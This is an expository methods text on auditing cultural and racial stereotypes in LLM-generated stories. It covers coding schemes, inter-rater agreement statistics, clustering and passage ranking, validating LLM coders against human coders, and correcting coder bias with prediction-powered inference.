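An auditor can't write a code for something she doesn't notice, so Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the categories in *TALES* from the comments of people who know the places in the stories. They recruited nine people for three focus groups and fifteen more for individual surveys at an academic institution in India. The participants read English stories that GPT-4 had written about festivals, weddings, childhoods and daily life in their own regions. They marked whatever seemed wrong and explained why.

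Two of the researchers and an outside colleague coded the comments independently. The team then grouped the resulting 18 codes into seven categories: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, language errors and logical errors. One researcher applied these categories to all the comments to check that nothing was missing. The team settled disagreements by discussion and chose not to calculate an agreement score, because they considered judgments about culture inherently subjective.

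An outsider could have caught some of the errors. Many readers would question a temple priest called Father Thomas, and anyone could check on a map whether a desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur. Someone who hasn't lived in the places described would miss other errors. One story has stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar selling chicken tikka, which would upset visitors to the temple. In another, a wedding guest wears a mundavalya, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. A third presents khakhra, a ready-to-eat Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast. An outside coder might well have recorded all three as convincing local detail.

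Clichés are even harder to code, because their details can be accurate. One participant objected to a story that called filter coffee a staple of "every South Indian household", since many people there prefer tea. Another summed up the stories by saying, "I would say the writer is not from India."

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues had six models write 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages. Each of 108 annotators from 71 places read five stories set in their own city, town or village. The annotators had an hour of training, written definitions of the seven categories with examples, and an "Other" category for anything else. They marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.4 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one.

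The 88% includes misspellings and slips of logic, so it is not a rate of stereotyping. Language errors were the most common kind outside English. Each annotator also read a personalized set of stories, so differences between places may partly reflect how strict each annotator was.

Counting errors alone can reward a model for being vague. Llama 3.3 had the fewest marked passages (3.5 per story) but also the fewest references to foods, customs, places and other cultural specifics (46 per story). Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 marked passages and 87 such references per story. An audit of cultural portrayal therefore needs a code for specific detail as well as codes for errors.

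A quiz would have missed many of these problems. The researchers turned the marked passages into questions, and the models answered 77% of the English ones correctly on average. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes, so they could often answer correctly about details they had gotten wrong in their stories. None of the seven categories covers who helps whom, though, and a story with accurate food and clothing could still have a helpless heroine.

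### One plot in many settings

The bakery stories use the same words but give their characters different roles. Rettberg and Wigers found nearly the reverse in their 11,800 stories for 236 countries, where the words differ a great deal from country to country. Palestinian stories mention trees far more often than any others, and the trees are always olives. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning "The Last Train", while 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones are called "The Whispering Pines". Someone who looked only at the words could conclude that the model writes a different kind of story for each country.

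The plots hardly vary. Rettberg and Wigers marked the plot points of the Norwegian stories by hand and charted the steps around the forest spirits' warning. The heroine has often just come back from the city, and her grandmother's tale, an old map or a diary sends her into the forest. She responds to the warning by organizing the villagers or coming to terms with herself, and the village becomes an example to others. The typical American heroine also comes home from the city, and she decides to stay after reviving her town. The six codes above would give almost the same answers for both plots: the heroine acts, resolves a social conflict, and her community changes.

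Rettberg and Wigers contrast the Norwegian plot with the folktales about Askeladden, the "Ash Lad". He leaves an oppressive family, beats his opponents with tricks, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. The comparison shows that the model's story isn't the best-known Norwegian one. But recent Norwegian short stories would have been a fairer baseline, since the prompt didn't ask for a folktale.

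The six codes are too coarse for the Israeli and Palestinian stories. In both sets, the characters usually respond to conflict with festivals, art and stories about their heritage. But in one Palestinian story, Israeli soldiers with raised batons advance on a group of young men among the olive trees. The opponents in the Israeli stories are vaguer, such as masked individuals who try to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. All of these conflicts fall under the code "social", so an auditor studying these stories would have to add a code for who causes the conflict.

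Rettberg and Wigers report that the stories "overwhelmingly" follow one plot, but they don't count how many do. They mention exceptions, such as Indian heroines who leave their villages to get an education, although many of these return. Rettberg did most of the reading, closely for four countries and by sampling for many others. Coding five random stories per country with a fixed codebook would have meant reading 1,180 stories. It would have replaced "overwhelmingly" with a percentage, but it would not have explained why the stories were so similar. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity, but they can't tell because they used only one model and one basic wording.

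## Whether readers agree, and what their agreement shows

A codebook can include a rule that counts Amina's move to Lagos as a new start, but two people may still apply that rule differently to the heroine of another story. To find out how often this happens, an auditor has at least two coders answer the same questions about the same stories without seeing each other's answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

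Suppose two coders read 100 stories and decide whether each heroine starts a new life.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 40 | 15 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 35 |

Percentage agreement is the share of stories to which both coders give the same answer, here (40 + 35) / 100, or 75%. That sounds respectable until one considers that two people tossing coins would agree on about half of the stories. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

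κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each kept her number of yes answers but assigned them to stories at random. Coder A says yes to 55% of the stories and coder B to 50%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.55 × 0.50, or 27.5%, and both would say no to 0.45 × 0.50, or 22.5%, so chance agreement is 50%. The coders actually agreed on 75% of the stories, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With only 100 stories, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.33 to 0.67.

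The same percentage of agreement means more when a question has more possible answers. If the coders had chosen among seven equally common answers, they would have agreed by chance on one story in seven, and 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.71.

Percentage agreement is more misleading when a code is rare. Suppose the coders now look for heroines who repair a machine. Both say yes to 2 stories, both say no to 92, and each says yes to 3 that the other rejects. They agree on 94% of the stories, but nearly all of those are stories they both rejected. Each coder says yes to 5%, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, and kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. They agreed on only two of the eight stories that either coder marked. Yet both would report that 5% of heroines repair a machine, so an auditor who compared only their totals would think they agreed perfectly.

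This kappa would also change a lot if coder B had made one decision differently. It would be 0.52 if she had accepted one more of the stories that coder A marked, and 0.19 if she had rejected one of the two they both marked. For a rare code, the auditor should report all four counts and test the coders on more stories, including some chosen because they probably contain the code.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

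α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The auditor finds the expected disagreement by pooling everyone's answers. In the first example, the 200 answers include 105 yeses and 95 noes, so two answers drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 105 × 95 / (200 × 199), or 0.501. The coders differed on 25% of the stories, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.501, or 0.50. In the rare case it is 0.37. Both results match kappa to two decimal places, so alpha adds little when there are two coders and a yes-or-no question. It becomes useful when there are more coders, when some of them have skipped stories, or when the answers have an order. For example, two coders disagree more if one says the heroine mostly acts and the other says others mostly act than if the second says "about equal". If the three answers are numbered 1 to 3 and the differences are squared, the larger disagreement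 counts four times as much.

### What counts as enough

The most familiar labels for kappa come from the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and higher ones almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff is stricter, advising researchers to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. The coders in the first example are moderately reliable by Landis and Koch's standard but not reliable enough to use by Krippendorff's.

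Whether the disagreement affects an auditor's finding depends on which stories the readers disagree about, so she cannot judge it by a general threshold. Suppose half of the 100 stories in the first example are about white women and half are about Black women, and the answers divide as follows.

| | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 25 | 15 |
| Only A says yes | 2 | 13 |
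| Only B says yes | 3 | 7 |
| Both say no | 20 | 15 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| New starts according to A | 54% | 56% |
| New starts according to B | 56% | 44% |

The totals and the overall kappa of 0.50 are the same as before, but coder A finds almost no difference between the groups, while coder B finds a difference of 12 percentage points. This could easily happen if the stories about Black women include more heroines like Amina, who starts over partly for the sake of others. An auditor should therefore calculate agreement separately for each group. Few codebooks include this step, though it requires no extra coding.

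Coding errors that are equally common in both groups are more likely to hide a difference than to invent one. Suppose that heroines really start over in 50% of one group's stories and 30% of the other's, and that a coder reverses one answer in ten. The coder will then record about 50% and 34%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the auditor needs about 148 stories per group to detect it instead of 93.

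### Coding alone and deciding together

Many teams discuss each story until they agree on a code, as Bhagat and colleagues did with their Indian readers' comments. This produces one set of codes but no measure of agreement. Reporting 100% agreement would be meaningless, since the coders had to keep talking until they agreed.

Discussion is still useful, because one coder may have missed a sentence, or may know what a mundavalya is when the other doesn't. But a student may also give way to the professor who wrote the codebook. The auditor can save the independent answers, calculate agreement from them, and only then have the coders discuss the stories they coded differently. The agreement figure then describes the coders' separate work, and the final codes are probably somewhat better than one would expect from that figure.

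A third procedure is to have colleagues review one analyst's interpretations. Bonil and colleagues did this and believe it made their analysis more reliable and less biased. Such a review can catch a far-fetched reading, but a colleague who has just been told that Ana's story defines her by her ancestors will easily see it. The review therefore tests whether an interpretation is defensible, but not whether anyone else would have arrived at it on their own.

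### An audit of college admission essays

Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long (2025) report an audit with independent coding in *AI constructs gendered struggle narratives*. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, for 160 college application essays of about 300 words. The prompts gave the applicant one of six gender identities or none, and also varied in other ways, such as whether the request seemed to come from the applicant. The models wrote an essay in 138 cases and refused or offered coaching in the rest.

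The codebook drew on narrative psychology, which studies how people understand themselves through the stories they tell about their lives. One code was for essays about overcoming how society views or treats the writer. Three students trained with the codebook and then independently coded the same ten essays. The team calculated agreement, clarified the codes and repeated the exercise twice with new essays. In the third round, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two coders, reached 0.73. Each student then coded a share of the remaining essays alone. The students did not see the prompts or know which features the researchers had varied.

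Thirteen of the 14 essays for transgender girls and 15 of the 16 for transgender boys were about overcoming society's treatment of the writer, while essays for applicants of unstated gender rarely were. A difference this large would appear even if much of the coding were careless. The smaller findings need more caution because Fitzsimons and colleagues tested 18 codes against five features of the prompts. One would expect four or five false positives from 90 tests at the 5% level, and some of the 18 significant results they report have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05.

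The agreement figure is weaker than it looks because it comes from only ten essays and the paper gives one value for the whole codebook. Near-perfect agreement about whether an essay mentions a teacher could be hiding poor agreement about how much agency the writer has. Once the three students were coding separate essays, nobody could tell whether their standards were drifting apart. Occasionally giving all three the same essay, without telling them which one, would have revealed any drift.

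Fitzsimons and colleagues call their agreement of 0.73 "moderate to strong". Landis and Koch would call it substantial, and Krippendorff would allow only tentative conclusions. People with similar backgrounds can also agree because they overlook the same things, and the three students were all women at the same highly selective American university. The researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the coding.

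### The case against agreement scores

Bonil and colleagues cite this audit as an example of the counting they chose not to do. They take from Maxwell's 1992 article the principle that different kinds of understanding require different kinds of evidence. A reading should therefore be judged by whether it is plausible, coherent and grounded in the text and its context, not by the criteria of an experiment. They also cite the linguist Jack Grieve, who argues that a study of language may fail to replicate because social life varies rather than because of a faulty method.

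The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a widely used approach called reflexive thematic analysis, go further and treat the researcher's own perspective as a resource for the analysis. They argue that a high agreement score may show only that two people have been trained to code alike, and that requiring agreement pushes researchers toward shallow codes.

The stories of Eleanor and Amara show that the worry about shallow codes is justified. Two coders would agree almost perfectly on whether a story mentions a grandmother. Both stories do, so this code would show no difference between the white heroine and the Black one. The stories differ in what each grandmother passes on, and coders will disagree more about that. An auditor who dropped every code with a kappa below 0.80 might keep the code for mentioning a grandmother and lose the code for what she passes on.

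An audit, however, makes a public claim about how often something happens, and other people must be able to check it. If a company learns that its model usually writes Black heroines as speaking for their people, its engineers will want to count such stories themselves. In the invented example above, one coder finds new starts in 56% of the stories about Black women and the other in 44%. Even if both readings are plausible, there is no single rate to report until someone explains the difference.

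Grieve's point also has less force here than in the study of human communities, which researchers can't rerun. An auditor can send the same prompt to the same model version a thousand times and measure how much the stories vary, at least until the company withdraws the model.

These positions conflict less once the auditor separates her claims about frequency from her interpretations of single passages, to which a kappa would add nothing. If the coders still disagree about something she wants to count after several rounds of work on the definition, she can keep the code, report each coder's rate separately, and describe the stories they disagreed on. Sometimes the disagreement is itself worth reporting, for instance if thoughtful readers can't agree on whether Ana's inherited strength honors her or confines her.

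### The charge of picking passages

Critics of discourse analysis complain that analysts choose the passages that suit their politics. Henry Widdowson, a British applied linguist, wrote of Fairclough's work that "interpretation in support of belief takes precedence over analysis in support of theory". Stubbs (1997) quotes him in *Whorf's Children*, a friendlier critique. Stubbs thinks many observations in critical discourse analysis are correct, but asks how anyone could tell when analysts rarely explain how they chose their texts or compare them with ordinary usage.

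One of Stubbs's examples is sentences that leave out who did something, such as "the family was evicted". Critical analysts often read this grammar as hiding who is responsible. But the writer may also have named the landlord a line earlier, considered him irrelevant or wanted a shorter sentence. If the grammar doesn't settle the meaning, the analyst must be supplying it from her own knowledge, and she may find what she expected. Stubbs adds that the same problem applies to absences, because an analyst can always look for something in the wrong place and then report it as hidden.

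Critics who accuse discourse analysts of selecting passages are open to the same charge if they quote only the weakest analyses. De Beaugrande (2006), in *The Case against Critical Discourse Analysis Reopened*, compares Widdowson's 2004 book to a game of bowling in which someone sets up one pin at a time where the bowler can't miss.

Such complaints are much older than the dispute about critical discourse analysis. Ryan (1999), in *Measuring the Typicality of Text*, quotes the sociologist Howard Becker, who observed in 1958 that readers of qualitative research learn little or nothing about the evidence for its conclusions. An auditor of generated stories can do much to address this problem, because she can produce texts easily and control how they are generated.

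Random selection is the easiest remedy. The analyst decides in advance how many stories to read closely, then picks them at random. She can also pick some of the quotations in her report at random from the stories that received a given code, so that readers see ordinary examples as well as striking ones. Another way, described in Ryan's article, is to use the coders' agreement to identify the most typical texts. A passage that every coder independently marked for ancestry is a safer illustration than one that a single analyst found moving.

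But random selection can't fix a badly chosen pool. Stubbs discusses a book on how the British media portrayed poverty, which used texts from ten days in 1991. Its editors had chosen the dates in advance and called the sample representative, but no major event put poverty in the news during those days, and coverage would have looked different if one had. Similarly, fifty stories drawn at random from a model's responses to a single prompt represent only what the model writes for that prompt.

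The auditor should also search for counterexamples in all the stories, not just those she has read closely. Baker and Levon (2015), in *Picking the right cherries?*, describe a project on how British newspapers wrote about refugees and migrants. Researchers who closely read 439 articles concluded that favorable arguments hardly ever appeared. Their colleagues searched the full 140 million words and found a small number of articles that made such arguments. In an audit of stories like Ana's, the auditor would look for Black heroines who start over and white heroines who speak for their ancestors, and report how many there are.

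Blinding keeps coders from knowing which group a story is about. Fitzsimons and colleagues hid the prompts, but an essay that describes the writer's transition still reveals the group. In stories, a program can replace names and delete words for race, but coders will still recognize the group of a heroine whose ancestors lived through slavery. The auditor can test the blinding by asking coders to guess the group. With two equally common groups, they should be right about half the time if the blinding works. If they are right 90% of the time, it has failed, and she should report this.

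Finally, the auditor can publish the texts. Bonil and colleagues planned to release their 82 stories once a journal accepted the paper, which would let anyone check their reading of Amina. In *Corpus-based discourse analysis*, Bednarek, Schweinberger and Lee (2024) give researchers a checklist that includes publishing the texts and the coding manual, and reflecting on one's own position and possible biases. They note that an auditor who works alone can still check her consistency by coding the same texts twice and comparing the results. She should leave a few weeks between rounds so that she doesn't remember her answers.

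### When several analysts study the same texts

Agreement scores measure how closely analysts' answers match on questions that someone has already written. They can't show whether two analysts would have thought of the same questions, but linguists have tested this in several experiments.

In *If on a Winter's Night Two Researchers…* (Marchi and Taylor, 2009), the two researchers studied how British journalists write about their own profession. They had similar training, used the same software on the same 23 million words of news, and did not discuss their results. One started from lists of frequent and distinctive words and concluded that journalists often talk about themselves. The other started from her own ideas and from books by journalists, and concluded that journalists nearly always talk about other, worse journalists.

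Marchi and Taylor later decided that this apparent contradiction was partly an agreement, because both had noticed that journalists write about "the media" as if they didn't belong to it. That seems right, but they were judging their own findings and had an obvious interest in reconciling them. Other findings didn't overlap. For example, only the second researcher examined the metaphors that describe reporters as hounds and beasts. Marchi and Taylor warn that even if they had agreed, both could have been wrong, and they think their question was too broad for a strict test.

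Baker later gave five analysts the same collection of newspaper articles about foreign doctors. According to Baker and Levon, about a quarter of the findings appeared in at least three of the five reports, and about two-thirds appeared in only one. The shared findings mostly concerned frequent portrayals of the doctors, such as having poor English or being incompetent, while findings made by only one analyst tended to concern rarer portrayals.

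Baker and Levon then compared their own analyses. Baker used software on more than 40 million words from newspaper articles about masculinity, while Levon closely read 51 of the articles. They found no contradictions between their results, but shared only about 10 of the 34 findings in their summary. Both found that the newspapers portrayed Black men as violent and as victims of discrimination. Only Levon noticed that the articles also portrayed some Black men as successful but inauthentic. They used different methods on different amounts of text, so the differences in their findings can't be attributed to personal judgment alone.

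The largest experiment had a similar result. For *Triangulating methodological approaches in corpus linguistic research*, edited by Baker and Egbert (2016), ten experts each applied a different method to the same 400,000 words from online question-and-answer forums. Egbert and Baker recall in *Using Corpus Methods to Triangulate Linguistic Analysis* that most of the experts made discoveries nobody else did. There were fewer shared findings and very few contradictory ones. Egbert and Baker (2016) also report in *Research synthesis* that some experts answered a question the editors hadn't asked.

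None of these analysts studied generated stories, which are so repetitive that readers might overlap more. But the low overlap suggests that an analyst who doesn't mention a pattern may never have looked for it, so the omission is poor evidence against a pattern that someone else reports. For the same reason, an auditor can't safely conclude that a model has no problem because one careful reader found none. Two or three people should first read a sample separately and write down whatever they notice. The auditor can then turn each observation into a code, including those that only one person made, and have every coder apply it to a new set of stories. If a pattern that one reader noticed is really there, the others should now be able to find it.

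## Extending the reading to thousands of stories

Telling a rate of 35% from one of 45% takes 376 stories per group. An audit of two groups, ten models and three languages therefore needs more than 22,000 stories, which is too many for any team to read closely. Auditors can use software to choose which stories people read, or they can have a language model apply the codebook to all of them and check a sample of the results themselves.

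### Clustering the stories before reading

For *Clustering Discourses*, Bonil and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B write 2,100 stories in Portuguese, half about Black women and half about white women. Half the prompts named the heroine, using names from the most popular in 105 countries, with each name used equally often for both races. The other half did not specify a name.

The researchers used an embedding model, BGE-M3, to turn each story into a list of 1,024 numbers. They then used DBSCAN, a clustering program that groups points with enough close neighbors and sets isolated points aside as outliers. They chose the program and its settings by a score that rewards compact, well-separated clusters. This method picks the best-scoring grouping among those they tried, but it doesn't show that the model has exactly three kinds of story.

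Bonil and colleagues read six stories in each of the three clusters: the three with the smallest average distance from the others and the three with the largest. The first three should be typical, and the last three show how much the theme varies. The researchers also give each cluster's make-up by race.

| Cluster | About Black women | What the analysts found |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming social obstacles | 98% | Realistic stories in which the heroine faces racism or poverty and becomes a doctor, teacher or community leader |
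| Myth and ancestry | 100% | Legends about queens, healers and priestesses with magical powers |
| Self-fulfillment | 2% | A heroine feels that something is missing and finds a purpose, often through art |
| Outliers | 53% | Not read |

In the first cluster, Aisha becomes beloved in her community and proves that one person can make a difference. In the second, a Black Queen drives off an invading army with storms and fires. In the third, Sophia has a stable career but feels restless and ends up sharing her art with the world. Sophia's story closely resembles Emily's, although it comes from a different model and a collection 25 times as large. This resemblance makes the earlier reading more credible.

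Before clustering, the researchers tested the embeddings by training classifiers to predict from them whether a story was about a Black or a white woman. Average accuracy was 94.9%, and some settings reached 100%. They take this as a sign that the embeddings represent the stories well, but the prompts name the heroine's race, and the stories may repeat it. Terms such as "Black woman" and "skin" stand out in their word cloud for the stories about Black women. A classifier could do well by detecting such words even if the plots were identical.

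The clusters may have the same problem, since they come from the same numbers. To check, an auditor can delete the words for race and skin color, replace the names with a placeholder and repeat both steps. If accuracy falls to about 50%, the classifier was relying on those words and names. If it stays high, the stories differ in some other way, which could be as simple as a setting used more often for one group. The auditor still has to read the stories to find out what the difference is.

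### What six stories per cluster leave out

The table shows that 98% of the self-fulfillment stories are about white women. An auditor needs the reverse figure, the share of stories about white women that are about self-fulfillment, which depends on the sizes of the clusters. Bonil and colleagues give only percentages, which could be the same whether a tenth or nine-tenths of the stories were outliers. If nine-tenths were, the three clusters would describe only about 210 of the 2,100 stories.

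The outliers are also the obvious place to look for counterexamples, such as Black heroines who take up painting. The outliers are split almost evenly between the races, so the sharp division in the clusters may not apply to them.

Six stories is a small sample even for describing one cluster. If a theme occurs in a fifth of a cluster's stories, a random sample of six will miss it about 26% of the time. If all six stories contain magic, the share of the whole cluster that does could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. These six were not chosen at random, so they can't support even that estimate.

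A better use of clustering is to organize a random sample. The auditor draws stories at random from every cluster and from the outliers, codes them, and weights the results:

rate for a group = sum of (share of the group's stories in cluster h × rate of the feature in cluster h).

Suppose 30% of the stories about white women are in the self-fulfillment cluster and the rest are outliers. If heroines start a new life in 80% of the cluster stories and 40% of the outliers, the overall rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%. Someone who read only the cluster would report 80%.

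### Ranking passages for experts

Desimone and Alonso Alemany use word scores to choose passages for experts to read; they don't sort whole stories. They had Llama 3.3 70B write Spanish stories from matched prompts. For example, Ana goes to a work meeting in both prompts, but she is blind in one and wears glasses in the other. Their program merged related phrases, scored them by log-rate ratio and ignored scores between −0.5 and 0.5, because random splits of the texts often produced differences of that size.

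Each candidate passage was three sentences from a story about a disabled character, with a word for disability in the middle sentence. The passage's score was the sum of the scores of its expressions, and an expression inside a longer one was not counted separately.

In a high-scoring passage, Ana, who is disabled, proves that anyone can overcome obstacles with determination and the right support, and her story inspires many people. The phrase "became an inspiration" has a score of 1.57, so it is about 4.8 times as common in the stories about disabled characters. Desimone and Alonso Alemany recognize this as "inspiration porn", a critical term for portrayals that use disabled people to uplift others. In a low-scoring passage, Juan glides along a park path in his wheelchair, past families and laughing friends, so the model can evidently write about a disabled man without using him to inspire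 others.

However, the expression about inspiration contributes only about 5% of the first passage's score. About 60% comes from four expressions that each score 4.42, including "inclusive and accessible" and "barriers that could". The identical scores suggest that some of these expressions never occurred in the comparison stories, since the method replaces infinite scores with the largest finite one. Words about barriers and accessibility arguably belong to the topic of disability, and unless experts remove them beforehand, a harmless passage about a ramp could score higher than a patronizing one. Adding up scores also tends to rank long passages higher, which the auditor can avoid by dividing each total by the passage's length.

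The ranking saves experts a lot of reading, but it selects extreme passages and can't show how common they are. Experts also can't tell who solves the problem at the end of the story, because they see only three sentences. The auditor should mix random passages in with the top-ranked ones and hide the ranks. If experts call 70% of the top passages patronizing and 10% of the random ones, the ranking works, and the 10% estimates how common the problem is. Desimone and Alonso Alemany present their study as a proof of concept and interpret the example passages themselves, without reporting expert ratings.

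### Turning the codebook into a prompt

An LLM coder receives a story and the codebook, and returns an answer for each code. Trained human coders fill gaps in a codebook with conventions they have learned, which a model may not share. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) describes advice to replace these conventions with explicit rules and to ask the model for its reasoning before its label. For the question of who resolves the conflict, the prompt would include the rule about decisions and the example of the grandson and the banking app.

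The auditor can also ask the coder to quote the sentence that contains the decisive step. *LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for coding fictional characters, warns that a model can attribute one character's actions to another. The quote helps the auditor catch this mistake. In the bakery stories, crediting Samira with Lars's plan would reverse the finding.

LLM coders match a human's labels much more closely when they have clear rules. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six LLM coders labeled transcripts of users putting pressure on chatbots. Their kappas against the author's labels were between 0.84 and 0.91 with a full codebook, but between 0.68 and 0.81 with a simpler set of marker rules. The author also developed the codebook, so these figures measure how well it conveyed one person's judgment, not whether others would share it.

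The wording of a prompt can change the model's answers even when the coding rules stay the same. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) recommends testing several prompts that mean the same thing and using the majority answer. The auditor should also send each story in a separate request, so that one story can't influence how the model codes the next. She then stops changing the model and the prompts, and validates them on stories she didn't use to write the prompts.

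### Where LLM coders match people

To check the model's coding, two people code a random sample from each group without seeing the model's answers. The auditor compares the model with each person and the two people with each other, separately for every code and group. Running the model twice doesn't replace this check. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reran its model judge on 200 responses and got the same stereotype label for 94% of them. Because the judge could have repeated its mistakes, the researchers also had two people label 150 responses.

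*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides the most encouraging recent evidence. Thirteen models and three doctoral students coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and those models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also had trouble with the texts the students disagreed on. When the researchers clarified one codebook, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that.

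The students had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. Still, the result suggests that a model's disagreement with a person often points to an unclear rule. The researchers recommend having several models code the texts and having people check the ones the models disagree on. If some stories remain ambiguous, the auditor can report a range. For example, if 350 of 1,000 stories clearly contain a new start and another 100 are ambiguous, the rate is between 35% and 45%.

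A model's low agreement with human coders doesn't always mean it coded poorly. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five models and three trained people apply 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. They measured overlap by dividing the number of codes both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. The average was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between models and people. But when an expert compared pairs of codings without knowing their source, the expert preferred the human one in 51.5% of the cases where they chose one, which was not a significant difference from the model's share.

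The results varied greatly by code. For a code for support at different levels of difficulty, the expert endorsed 86% of the disputed human uses but only 27% of the models' uses. For a code about deep questions, the expert endorsed 23% of the human uses and 65% of the models'. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are still needed for codes that depend on unstated intentions. They used only one expert, so another might have sided with the human coders more often.

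Tests on stories also give mixed results. Models do well at extracting facts the text states outright. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* checked 1,500 samples by hand and found that its model reliably extracted characters' explicitly stated gender and ethnicity. Roles are harder. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two model judges and four people identified the higher-status character and the main character in 100 narratives. For status, the judges' kappas with the human majority were 0.68 and 0.73, about as high as the people's agreement with one another. For the main character, they were only 0.53 and 0.51, compared with 0.68 among the people. The status result is encouraging for coding dominant and subordinated characters, but most of the other codes depend on identifying the main character.

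*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) measured agreement on how much conflict a passage contains, and found alphas of 0.64 to 0.75 between models and people, compared with 0.77 between people. However, the StoryScope model's answers on who takes the initiative rarely matched Sedaghat Payam's, and a model judge in the bedtime-story study by Muthukumarana and colleagues agreed poorly with people. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model can code initiative because it codes conflict well.

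### When the coder shares the model's bias

A language model used as a coder may miss stereotypes in the audited model's stories if both were trained on much the same text. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and three LLMs extracted the character's other attributes from the story. This produced 1,580 associations, including one between being Jewish and working in finance. The 23 models and a panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom then rated how harmful each association was.

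The models' and people's average ratings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.62. But the models rated stereotypes about education, employment and income as less harmful than people did, and these three attributes were also among those with the most harmful associations in the models' own stories. The pattern was similar across companies, so using a model from a different company as the coder may not solve the problem. The gaps were small, at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and a panel from another country might have given different ratings. Judging harm is also a different task from coding who makes the decisions in a story.

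A machine coder from the same family as the audited model may also overlook faults the two share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Adding a second machine coder may not help much, since two different kinds of automated judge made many of the same errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

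*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models on four tasks and found no consistent tendency to agree with annotators of one gender, race or level of education. This suggests that the models don't systematically adopt one group's opinions, but the study didn't test whether they read the same behavior differently in characters from different groups.

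An auditor can test this by swapping the groups in finished stories. She takes Anna's bakery story, makes the heroine Syrian and changes nothing else. If the coder now labels Lars as the planner, its label depends on nationality. She should run the swap on a hundred or so stories, in both directions. The test can miss errors caused by other features, such as dialect. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), for example, human coders understood the African American English in interviews with survivors of gun violence, while an automated coder gave too much weight to colloquialisms. To find errors like these, she needs the human-coded sample from each group.

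### Correcting the coder's errors

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which push labels in a consistent direction and may be larger for some groups. Suppose an LLM coder labels 1,200 stories about each of two groups and marks the main character as a victim in 40% of group A's stories and 30% of group B's. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 14, so it appears reliable. A person then codes 200 of each group's stories, chosen at random.

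| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say victim | 58 | 48 |
| Only the LLM coder says victim | 22 | 12 |
| Only the person says victim | 2 | 12 |
| Neither says victim | 118 | 128 |
| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Victims according to the LLM coder | 40% | 30% |
| Victims according to the person | 30% | 30% |

The difference disappears in the person's coding. If we take the person's answers as correct, the coder makes 24 errors in each group, and its kappa is respectable in both. But its errors cancel out in group B, while in group A nearly all of them are non-victims labeled as victims. An auditor who checked only kappa would have published a false difference between the groups.

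Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample to correct the machine's rate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the basic formula, which in this case is

corrected rate = LLM coder's rate in the other stories + average of (person's answer − LLM coder's answer) in the sample,

with "victim" counted as 1 and "not a victim" as 0. For group A this gives 40% + (30% − 40%), or 30%. For group B it gives 30% + 0, also 30%. The auditor must calculate the correction separately for each group. If she pooled the samples, she would subtract 5 points from both rates and leave the false difference intact.

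The correction removes the bias but brings back uncertainty, because the auditor estimates the machine coder's average error from only 200 stories per group. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the coder's answers by an adjustable weight. A weight of 0 removes the coder's answers from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In this example, the best weight is about 0.6.

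| Basis for the comparison | Difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM coder alone, 1,200 stories per group | 10 points | ±3.8 |
| Person alone, 200 stories per group | 0 points | ±9.0 |
| Corrected, weight 1 | 0 points | ±7.8 |
| Corrected, weight 0.6 | 0 points | ±6.7 |

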